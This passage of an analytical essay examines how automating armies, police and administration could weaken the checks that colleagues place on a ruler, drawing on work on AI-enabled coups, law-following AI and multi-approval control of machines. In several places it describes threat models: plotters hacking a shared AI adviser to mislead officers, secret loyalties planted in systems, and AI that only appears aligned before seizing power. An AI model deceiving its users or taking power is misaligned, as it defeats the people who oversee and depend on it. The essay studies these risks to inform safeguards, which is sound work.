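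The choice is especially awkward when a ruler watches his own officials. Suppose ten of his 2,000 senior officials and officers are plotting. A low threshold catches nine of the ten but also flags 5 percent of the loyal ones, about 100 people. If he arrests them all, he gives the other officials a reason to plot. A higher threshold flags only about ten loyal people but catches just four plotters, and the remaining six may be enough for a coup. Better software would catch more plotters and flag fewer loyal people, but it would have to be very accurate, because plotters are rare and careful and there are few past plots to train it on.

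Automation can also cut a ruler off from the facts. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares automated administration to the secretariats that came to run old empires while the rulers kept a ceremonial role. It discusses an automated scheme that billed welfare recipients for debts. The calculations were presumed correct, so poor people found it almost impossible to challenge a demand. Ministers continued the disastrous policy until the scale of the injustice forced a royal commission. The paper argues that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner.

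A ruler who depends on a machine's reports may share power with whoever controls what it reports, though not with the machine itself. In 1964 the KGB chairman, Semichastny, knew of the plot against Khrushchev and did not warn him. The official in charge of an automated surveillance system could likewise conceal a plot by deleting a few names from a list, and might need fewer accomplices.

### Taxpayers and workers

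Kulveit and his co-authors extend the argument from rulers' colleagues to whole populations. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. They argue that governments built schools and extended political rights more because of this need than out of goodwill. If AI systems produced most of a country's income, a government could fund itself by taxing the companies that owned those systems, and would lose much of its reason to look after everyone else.

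The closest existing parallel to a government that does not need its citizens' labour is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other resource income. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that such states depend less on their citizens and so become more independent of them. But not all rentier states neglect their citizens. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, attribute generous welfare in oil states largely to threats of revolt that rulers had to defuse. People whose labour a government does not need can therefore still make it serve them as long as they can endanger it, but automated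 police would weaken that power too.

The argument depends on AI becoming able to do most work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that the accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while machines needed many human workers, those workers could still strike.

Whether members of a ruling group need one another materially depends more on who owns the source of income than on how many people work for it. After 1688 the English Crown had to return to Parliament for money each year. A leader who personally controlled the robot factories and power stations would not need to ask anyone for money, but if a dozen colleagues owned them separately, he would still have to bargain with them, as a doge had to bargain with rich merchants. Automation makes labour less valuable and machines more valuable,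 but it would make a leader independent only if he came to own or command most of the machines.

The oil states also suggest that rulers who no longer need taxpayers still need allies. Kulveit et al. mention that these rulers use resource money to keep the army and leading families loyal. Automation might have a larger effect than oil because it could replace soldiers, while oil could only pay for them.

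*Automation and Repression* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Arda Gitmez and Mehdi Shadmehr, models a state that acts for the owners of capital and faces workers who may revolt. Automation moves income from wages to capital, which makes revolt more tempting. The state can respond by limiting automation, by taxing capital to pay for public services, or by spending a fixed fraction of output on repression. As automation proceeds, the state has to provide more public services to prevent revolt, while repression still takes the same fraction of output. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak, the state in this model eventually chooses repression.

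The long-run condition for repression is

β > α / (4 × (1 − χ) × (1 − R))

Here β is the reward that rebels expect relative to capital income per worker, α is how much workers value public services, χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds despite repression, and R is the fraction of output that repression costs. In one illustration, the economists set α at 4, χ at 0.05 and R at 0.65, which gives a threshold of about 3.0. They say AI surveillance could make repression cheaper. If R fell to 0.4, the threshold would drop to about 1.75, and the state would use force against much weaker threats.

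The model explains why owners as a class might want automated repression, but its state is a single actor, so it cannot predict whether the owners would keep sharing power with one another. The owners also pay for security forces that are willing to repress, and today that willingness depends on commanders. Gomes (2026) models a government that invests in digital surveillance and finds that a deeply autocratic regime can coexist with rapid AI progress if the surveillance works well. If it works badly, deeper authoritarianism goes with declining AI technology and falling output. This model also leaves out how a government's leaders control one another.

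### Dividing control of the machines

A ruling group could try to preserve its balance of power by dividing the automated forces among its members. Davidson and colleagues recommend that democracies do something similar by buying military AI from several independent suppliers and letting no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. In a junta, automated ships that obeyed only the navy's commander would give him the position Merino had in Chile.

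An owner of machines would be in a stronger position than an emir in one way, because properly built machines would not turn against him as Yalbugha's own mamluks did when he lost everything. In other ways, a balance of power among owners of machines looks more fragile than one among commanders of men.

Soldiers scatter or seek revenge when their leader falls, but a rival who seizes his machines can give them new instructions. In the model of shrinking juntas, members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can live together only because a fallen member's power disappears with him. If the members with 4 and 5 could seize the third member's 3 units of machines, the member with 4 could take 2 and the member with 5 could take 1, leaving each with 6, half of the total. In the model, two equal members are safe from each other. Any pair could make a similar deal, so each member has a reason to strike before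 the others do. The model leaves out how hard it is to trust an accomplice to hand over his share.

Automation could also shift the balance of power faster. A Mamluk sultan needed years to buy and train enough boys to outnumber his predecessors' men, and people in Cairo could see it happening. Davidson and colleagues describe a leader who uses AI systems to design weapons and automated factories to build them, with no human workers who might warn others. In Luo's model, a ruler who can grow stronger almost without limit cannot credibly promise restraint, so the opposition has to fight early. If one company's AI systems designed most of the machines, a single flaw might also let an intruder disable several members' forces at once.

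Automation would strengthen Paine's warning about armed partners. The defence minister who attacked Chad's government after the 1979 power-sharing deal needed soldiers willing to follow him. With automated forces he could have attacked on his own decision, so a ruler would have more reason to refuse such a partner a share of power.

The alternative is joint control, in which a single force acts only when, say, four of seven members approve. This resembles the Venetian fleet, which belonged to the republic and obeyed its councils. Joint control would keep any member from building up a private force, but it is only as safe as the system that checks the approvals, and somebody has to maintain that system. Either arrangement would probably require members to inspect one another's machines and code regularly. Without inspection, a member who suspected that a rival had gained a hidden advantage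 could not safely wait to find out.

### Depending on the people who build the machines

A ruler who replaced his generals with machines would depend on the people who supply chips, spare parts, electricity and software. A dispute in early 2026 suggests how strong that dependence could be. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian research institute CIGI, describes how the American armed forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to press reports, Claude helped with intelligence assessments and the planning of strikes, including the January raid that seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had long been the only AI company with access to the military's classified networks. It refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous lethal weapons until they were reliable enough, and relations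 with the Pentagon broke down.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because officers relied on its product, much as a minister can refuse a leader who needs his signature. But the Pentagon could look for another supplier, as a leader can look for another minister. By the selectorate model's logic, a supplier that the government can easily replace has to accept the government's terms. Buying from several companies protects a state against secret loyalties in any one company's systems, but it also makes each company's refusal less effective.

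Suppliers also take longer than soldiers to have an effect. A colonel who refuses an order stops it that night, but a company that withholds the next update or shipment of parts may cause no trouble for months, and a coup is usually over in days. The exception is a supplier who can switch the machines off remotely, who would be as dangerous to a ruler as a commander of the palace guard. The ruler would therefore want someone he trusted in charge of the company.

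Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that an AI boom could create a new class of elites who defer to the leader, in China and perhaps in the United States. Davidson and colleagues expect ordinary engineers to lose some of their leverage too. Once AI systems did the research, an executive could dismiss the staff who might have refused an improper request or made it public. The few firms that make the most advanced chips would be much harder to replace, but for most countries they are foreign. A foreign supplier may restrain a ruler without giving his colleagues at home any share of power.

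### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Armies have strong reasons to automate. On the night of 2 April 2026, enemy fire brought down an American F-15E over Iran, and rescuing its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses the episode to argue for sending robots forward and moving people back to remote-control stations. This is already happening in Ukraine, where uncrewed systems carry out a growing share of missions.

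Sources disagree about how much these weapons do alone. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concludes from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon yet navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a human pilot. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* reports that autonomous weapons are causing casualties in that war every day. Part of the disagreement must come from definitions, since many drones do some of these things alone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that drones that steer themselves succeed around 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones under constant manual control. Self-steering drones also take less skill to operate, which makes an operator easier to replace.

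Other projects are less advanced. An article in The Strategist says Ukrainian planners expect robots to lead assaults in the near future. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that China has tested drone swarms and "robot wolves" in teams with people in simulated urban combat. The states with the most powerful armed forces have shown little interest in limiting such weapons. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a United Nations resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to Vision of Humanity, a site about research on peace and conflict.

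All of this concerns fighting at the front, whereas people still guard capitals, arrest ministers and search their houses, the jobs that decide who rules. Surveillance of the public is more automated. According to Salzburg Global, Turkey and Myanmar have bought Russian and Chinese city surveillance systems, some of which put facial recognition into police body cameras. But Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, reject the assumption that AI one-sidedly helps autocracies.

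With partial automation, a leader may need fewer people but still depend on them. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace* reports that swarms in actual use have between several and several dozen drones, though in one demonstration a single soldier controlled more than 200. If each soldier independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing an improper order, about 50 in a force of 1,000 riflemen will refuse and the rest can carry on. If five operators control 200 drones each, there is a 77 percent chance that none of them refuses, but if any does, the leader loses at least a fifth of the force. He can choose and watch five people more carefully than a thousand, so he probably gains on balance. But each operator would control enough of the force to bargain with him, which no single rifleman does.

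A ruler also has to trust the machines to do what he tells them. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic first wanted to be sure that weapons run by its models would not fire on civilians or friendly soldiers, so the maker of a system already in military use did not think it ready to control weapons. Davidson and colleagues consider a worse failure, in which AI systems only appear to share their users' aims. A coup with such systems might succeed at first, until the machines took power for themselves. A ruler who entrusted his palace to them would be taking a serious risk, but that risk gives his colleagues little protection, because they cannot plan a rebellion around a malfunction or threaten him with one, and engineers may solve the problem before armies rely on the machines.

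AI might influence a coup well before it replaces any troops. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. Davidson and colleagues sketch a scenario in which plotters exploit this kind of trust. Most officers consult the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it so that it tells every officer the army already supports the coup. The officers have not been replaced and can still refuse, but each thinks he would be refusing alone.

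## Could norms, legitimacy or a party hold rulers together without those ties?

A ruler whose machines did the work of soldiers, police and officials would still have colleagues who could appeal to his conscience, point to a rule he had broken, dispute his right to command, or remind him of his promises to the party. These appeals depend on different people, so automation would weaken some sooner than others.

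### Whose cooperation each tie needs

A leader's own conviction can restrain him without anyone else's cooperation, but it would have to be much stronger if his colleagues posed no threat. In the earlier example, he held 0.4 of the power and could grab another 0.2. When his colleagues posed a moderate threat, a penalty c of just over 0.05 in guilt or lost friendship was enough to stop him. Without any threat, c has to exceed 0.2, the full gain.

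The example of five garrisons shows how more comes to depend on his conscience. It again assumes that each human garrison is equally likely to take either side, that his colleagues need three garrisons to remove him, and that they notice every grab.

| Garrisons automated | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | c needed to stop a grab of 0.2 | c needed to stop a grab of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
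| None | 0.50 | None | 0.10 |
| One | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Two | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.475 |
| Three or more | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A leader with a c of 0.15 keeps the bargain while all five garrisons are human. Once he has automated one, the same guilt would still keep him from a small theft but not from seizing the whole state. Guilt probably grows with the size of the betrayal, which would make a seizure less likely, but in the last row it would have to triple to stop him.

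Conviction must also pass to successors. If c is spread evenly among leaders between 0 and 0.25, four in five would keep the bargain under the moderate threat, and three in a row would keep it about half the time. Without any threat, only one in five would keep it, and the chance of three in a row is under 1 percent. The group also could not correct a bad choice of leader the way the Soviet Presidium did when it removed Khrushchev in 1964.

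Coordination restrains a ruler only if his colleagues can hurt him by acting together. In Myerson's example, a ruler with an income of 90 pays his captains 75 because they would all desert him if he cheated one. If machines could win his battles at a cost of 20, he would keep 70 instead of 15. The captains could still meet and agree that he had cheated, but their desertion would no longer hurt him. A clear rule would still help colleagues who controlled something else he needed, such as the factories or the software.

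Rules also matter as long as people command some of the troops. In an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that coup plotters win by convincing the armed forces that they have already won. Some plotters call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. An officer who knows that the others regard the coup as a breach of the rules is more likely to object, because he has more reason to expect that they will too. Automated regiments would obey whoever held the right credentials, so nobody could rally them with such a rule.

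Legitimacy matters when the people carrying out an order ask whether the person giving it has the right to do so. Hume thought that even the sultan of Egypt had to lead his Mamluks by their opinion. Davidson told Filan that leaders trying to escape the limits on their power still need ideologies and justifications that supporters can rally behind. He said AI systems would follow instructions with far fewer objections. He also thinks it might be legal under current American law to program military robots simply to obey the president.

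But somebody has to decide whose orders the machines follow. In August 1991 Soviet officers chose between the plotters and Yeltsin. Automated units would have checked a signature or a code, leaving the choice to the people who issued the codes. A few dozen engineers and security officials, and their views on who was entitled to command, might then matter as much as a garrison once did. The ruler could choose and watch them more closely than he could an army.

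Public opinion would also constrain rulers less. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread. The officers needed the rest of society to keep the country working, but he expects sufficiently powerful AI to let rulers replace people who refuse to cooperate.

Party careers depend on the leader's need for officials. In Magaloni's theory, the leader keeps his promises of promotion because disappointed officials may plot against him. If software did a regional secretary's work, the leader could abolish the post, and a secretary without staff or police would pose little threat as a plotter. The party might stay together, since its members would have nowhere else to go, but it would no longer restrain the leader. He could keep paying for posts, much as Venice's minor offices supported poor nobles, but his officials could not make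 him continue.

Automation might also stop parties from renewing the solidarity that Levitsky and Way trace to violent struggle, because a party that sent machines to fight would produce fewer veterans. Existing veterans would keep their loyalties for life, though in Eritrea thirty years of shared war did not protect the president's comrades from arrest.

### Why the ties might last for a while

Norms can outlast the conditions that produced them. Soviet leaders continued to retire defeated rivals rather than arrest them, even after the men who had feared Stalin were gone. A leader who has spent thirty years in committees may never consider governing without them.

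The Mamluk and Chinese cases suggest that such delays can be short. Al-Nasir Muhammad took a much larger share of Egypt's revenue five years after he regained the throne, and China's legislature removed the presidential term limit in Xi's sixth year as party leader. Both men had used the time to remove commanders who might have resisted. Automation might shorten this process, because a leader would not have to find loyal replacements for the men he dismissed.

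A leader may also want the respect of people whose judgement he values, and he cannot get that from colleagues who are too frightened to contradict him. Khrushchev, about to resign, took credit for ending the fear Stalin had inspired. He had already lost by then, so this is weak evidence that he would have put his colleagues' respect before his office. But it does suggest that even a domineering leader can care what sort of ruler he has been.

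The best hope for the leader's colleagues is to act while people still command enough of the armed forces. Davidson and colleagues argue that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against AI-enabled coups if they consider the matter "from behind the veil of ignorance", without knowing who would end up in power. Suppose seven members each hold a seventh of the power and expect that, without new protections, one of them will take everything. Each values a share at its square root, because the first part of it matters more to him than the last. Sharing is then worth 0.38 to each member, while a one in seven chance of having everything is worth only 0.14, so all seven would accept the protections.

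A member who thought his chance of winning was above 38 percent would refuse to agree. The group therefore has to agree before anyone becomes that confident, and the man in charge of the automation programme is likely to become confident first.

His colleagues may also fail to notice how far he has gone, because each step towards automation, like the dismissals in Svolik's model, has an innocent explanation. A head of government may want robots at the ministry gates because a guard fell asleep or because a rival state already has them. A rule that no automated unit may enter the capital without a vote of the whole council would be easier to apply than a general promise not to abuse the machines. It would work only if members were ready to act on the first breach, when the danger would still look small.

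### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Some lawyers propose building the power to refuse into AI agents. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should impose duties directly on agents that could do anything on a computer as well as a human expert, and that in high-stakes settings such as government these agents should serve their users only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

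An AI henchman would have less reason to obey the law than a selfish human official. Both might worry about getting their superior into trouble, but the official also fears being punished himself. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden under American law. If the warden were an AI, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not legally a person and the state may be immune.

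Fear of later punishment has mattered in oligarchies too. An official who remembers how Zhukov used old death warrants against Molotov and Kaganovich may hesitate to sign an arrest list. A machine would not have this reason to hesitate, because it has no career or old age to protect.

The proposal is about American government, but it bears on the basic difficulty of sharing power, which is that no court stands above the ruling group to enforce its bargains. Machines that obeyed a written charter over any individual member would come close to being such an enforcer. Suppose the charter ended a leader's term after ten years, and the machines guarding the palace then took orders only from his successor. His colleagues would not have to raise troops or wait for one another to act. The leader would expect almost certain removal if he stayed on, so self-interest alone would be enough to make him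 leave.

The leader could try to change the charter. China's legislature voted almost unanimously in 2018 to remove the presidential term limit, and machines that followed Chinese law would presumably have accepted the result. The members could make the charter harder to amend, for example by requiring everyone's consent, but then a single member could block a change that all the others needed.

The leader could change what the charter means instead of changing its text. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an AI agent relying on its own reasoning to decide whether an action is legal may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, and they would forbid it to count on bribing or intimidating the judges. But they note that many rules binding the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. This problem is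 worse under an oligarchy, because the leader may appoint the judges. In 1412 the emirs who had promised Sultan Faraj his safety found judges to rule that the pledge no longer applied. An AI agent guarding Faraj would have let his killers in if it had correctly predicted that ruling.

A ruler might also follow the charter's wording while evading its purpose. Deng governed China without taking the party's top title, so a machine that enforced only a limit on the general secretary's term would not have constrained him. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explores designing AI systems to follow legal principles and methods as well as rules. This might catch such evasions, but it would also give more influence to whoever decided what the principles were.

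Finally, he could change the machines. O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to test AI agents before using them in sensitive roles, and to reject any that score too low on obeying the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, likewise consider it essential to verify that government agents will obey the law even when their superiors tell them not to. The longer article also suggests chips that run only certified agents, much as Apple's hardware lets it control which apps people install on iPhones, and agents that refuse to deal with uncertified ones. These measures would make tampering harder, but a leader who appointed the testers or controlled the certificates could approve whatever he wanted. The other members would need their own testers, with the right to examine every version.

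O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from the forecast *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, that military AI systems might sit out a genuinely ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to the human military. This would stop the systems from imposing a mistaken reading of the law. But Davidson told Filan that if 90 percent of the systems did nothing in a crisis, a plotter might need only the other 10 percent to be secretly loyal. The more the systems had replaced human troops, the more their neutrality would help whoever moved first.

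None of this can yet be done as reliably as the idea requires. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current methods of training AI systems to stay within set limits often fail and offer no strong guarantee for more advanced agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to bear legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. Such an agent might have nothing a court could take away, so the law would have to rely on good design or on punishing the owners. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on such problems, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

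There is also a moral objection to relying on machines that follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues defend the law as a source of limits because, in a republic, it has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. That defence does not extend to laws that a small group makes for its own benefit. In August 1991 the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and law-following machines would probably have refused too, because the plotters had no lawful authority. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops into Beijing after the leadership decided to impose martial law. Machines built to follow that government's law would probably have gone in once it declared martial law. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that obeying the law is enough alone, and they leave room for AI agents to reason morally. But a ruling group that wanted reliable guards would have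 little reason to let its machines do so.

### Commands that need several people

The members could instead require several approvals before the machines acted, as in the joint control described earlier. This would not be a norm in the sense used here, because a member could physically withhold something the leader needed. It would deliberately restore material dependence, since the leader would need the members' secret codes instead of their regiments.

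The group would have to choose how many approvals to require. Suppose seven members, including the leader, hold one code each. If the leader tries to seize power, he can frighten or bribe each of the other six with a probability of 0.3. If the other six try to use the machines against him, each is willing with a probability of 0.5.

| Approvals required | Colleagues he must win over | Chance that he succeeds | Colleagues who must agree to move against him | Chance that they do |
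|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3 | 26% | 4 | 34% |
| 5 of 7 | 4 | 7% | 5 | 11% |
| 6 of 7 | 5 | 1% | 6 | 2% |
| 7 of 7 | 6 | Under 0.1% | Impossible without him | 0% |

Requiring many votes for every order makes it very hard for the leader to turn the machines on his colleagues, but it also protects him from them. He could fill the ministries with his own men without using troops, and his colleagues could not use force to stop him. The group could reduce the problem by requiring different numbers of votes for different orders. Four votes might be enough to end the leader's right to give commands, while six would be needed for any use of force in the capital. His colleagues could then dismiss him without attacking him.

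Four of the seven might also use their majority to cancel the other three codes and divide the state among themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues' model implies that they would stop there. If three of them expelled the fourth, two of the three could then expel the third, so each would risk being expelled next. A council of eight equal members is more stable than one of seven, because expelling anyone takes five votes, and those five would then have reason to expel one of their own. Real politicians might still gamble on being among the final four. But a cancelled code at least adds nothing to the survivors' strength, whereas a rival who captures a fallen member's robots can use them.

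Someone also has to maintain the system, and that person may be able to give himself or the leader a way around the votes. A ruling group could isolate and audit its technicians, as the Genoese did with their podestà. But the podestà was weaker than either clan, while a technician with access to the whole system might be stronger than all the members together. The members would have to divide the work so that no technician could change the system alone, and each member would need an expert he trusted to check it.

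These precautions depend on people, whom the leader could coerce or win over. He might hold a colleague's son hostage, or wait until four members were old and grateful to him. Each member would also have to believe that the others' codes worked. If the members used the system only out of habit, they might not discover that someone had disabled it until they tried to stop the leader.

### Fixing the rules permanently

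*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever human minds can do, would make it feasible to create an institution that pursued fixed goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and later members understand or value the founding rules differently. AI systems could run for as long as their hardware was replaced, and error-correcting storage could preserve an exact record of the original goals. If a new situation raised doubts about what the founders had wanted, the institution could consult that record, or AI systems that reproduced the founders' judgement.

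An institution of this kind would avoid the weakness of relying on conviction described above, because it would not need a long series of scrupulous leaders. The rules its founders wrote would determine whether it preserved collegial or personal rule. A group that settled its charter while power was still divided might keep it divided, but one that waited until a single member controlled the machines would probably preserve his supremacy.

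The claim goes far beyond the historical record. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly risk of collapse of about one in ten million. Venice would have had a 61 percent chance of surviving five centuries even if its yearly risk had been one in a thousand, so its long life is almost no evidence that an institution can reach a risk as low as one in ten million. Holden Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI might produce societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists this idea among the weakest points of his argument, calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supported it.

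Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this is feasible, but they don't predict that anyone will do it. Their case requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, and an institution strong enough to defend itself against everyone outside it. They imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to establish it. A single country's ruling group would face foreign rivals, and a charter that nobody could amend might prevent it from responding to them. The Venetian nobles governed by much the same rules for centuries, but those rules did not protect them from Napoleon.

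The makers of such an institution would want nobody to be able to change it once it was complete. The greatest danger would therefore come during construction, when some person or company had to install the final version and could add a secret loyalty that would last as long as the rules did. The members could inspect the work, but they would have to trust their inspection completely because they could not correct a mistake later.

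People outside the group might be worse off if it held together than if it broke apart, because outsiders have often gained when rulers quarrelled or died. Greek oligarchs who fell out with their colleagues sometimes led the common people against the oligarchy. In 1988 the Chilean commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers, which helped return the country to elected government. Mao's death allowed the party to abandon collective farming within a few years. A united group with obedient machines and an unchangeable charter would give outsiders no such opportunities.

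Collegial rule might still be less dangerous to outsiders than personal rule, since several people can veto an order that one reckless ruler would give. But members of a secure oligarchy need to agree only on how to treat one another. A rule that divides power among seven people doesn't require them to feed or consult anyone else, and they would have few selfish reasons to do so if they no longer needed workers, soldiers or taxpayers. The members' protections against one another could also block reform. If every change required six of seven votes, two members who profited from an abuse could preserve it for as long as the machines obeyed the charter.
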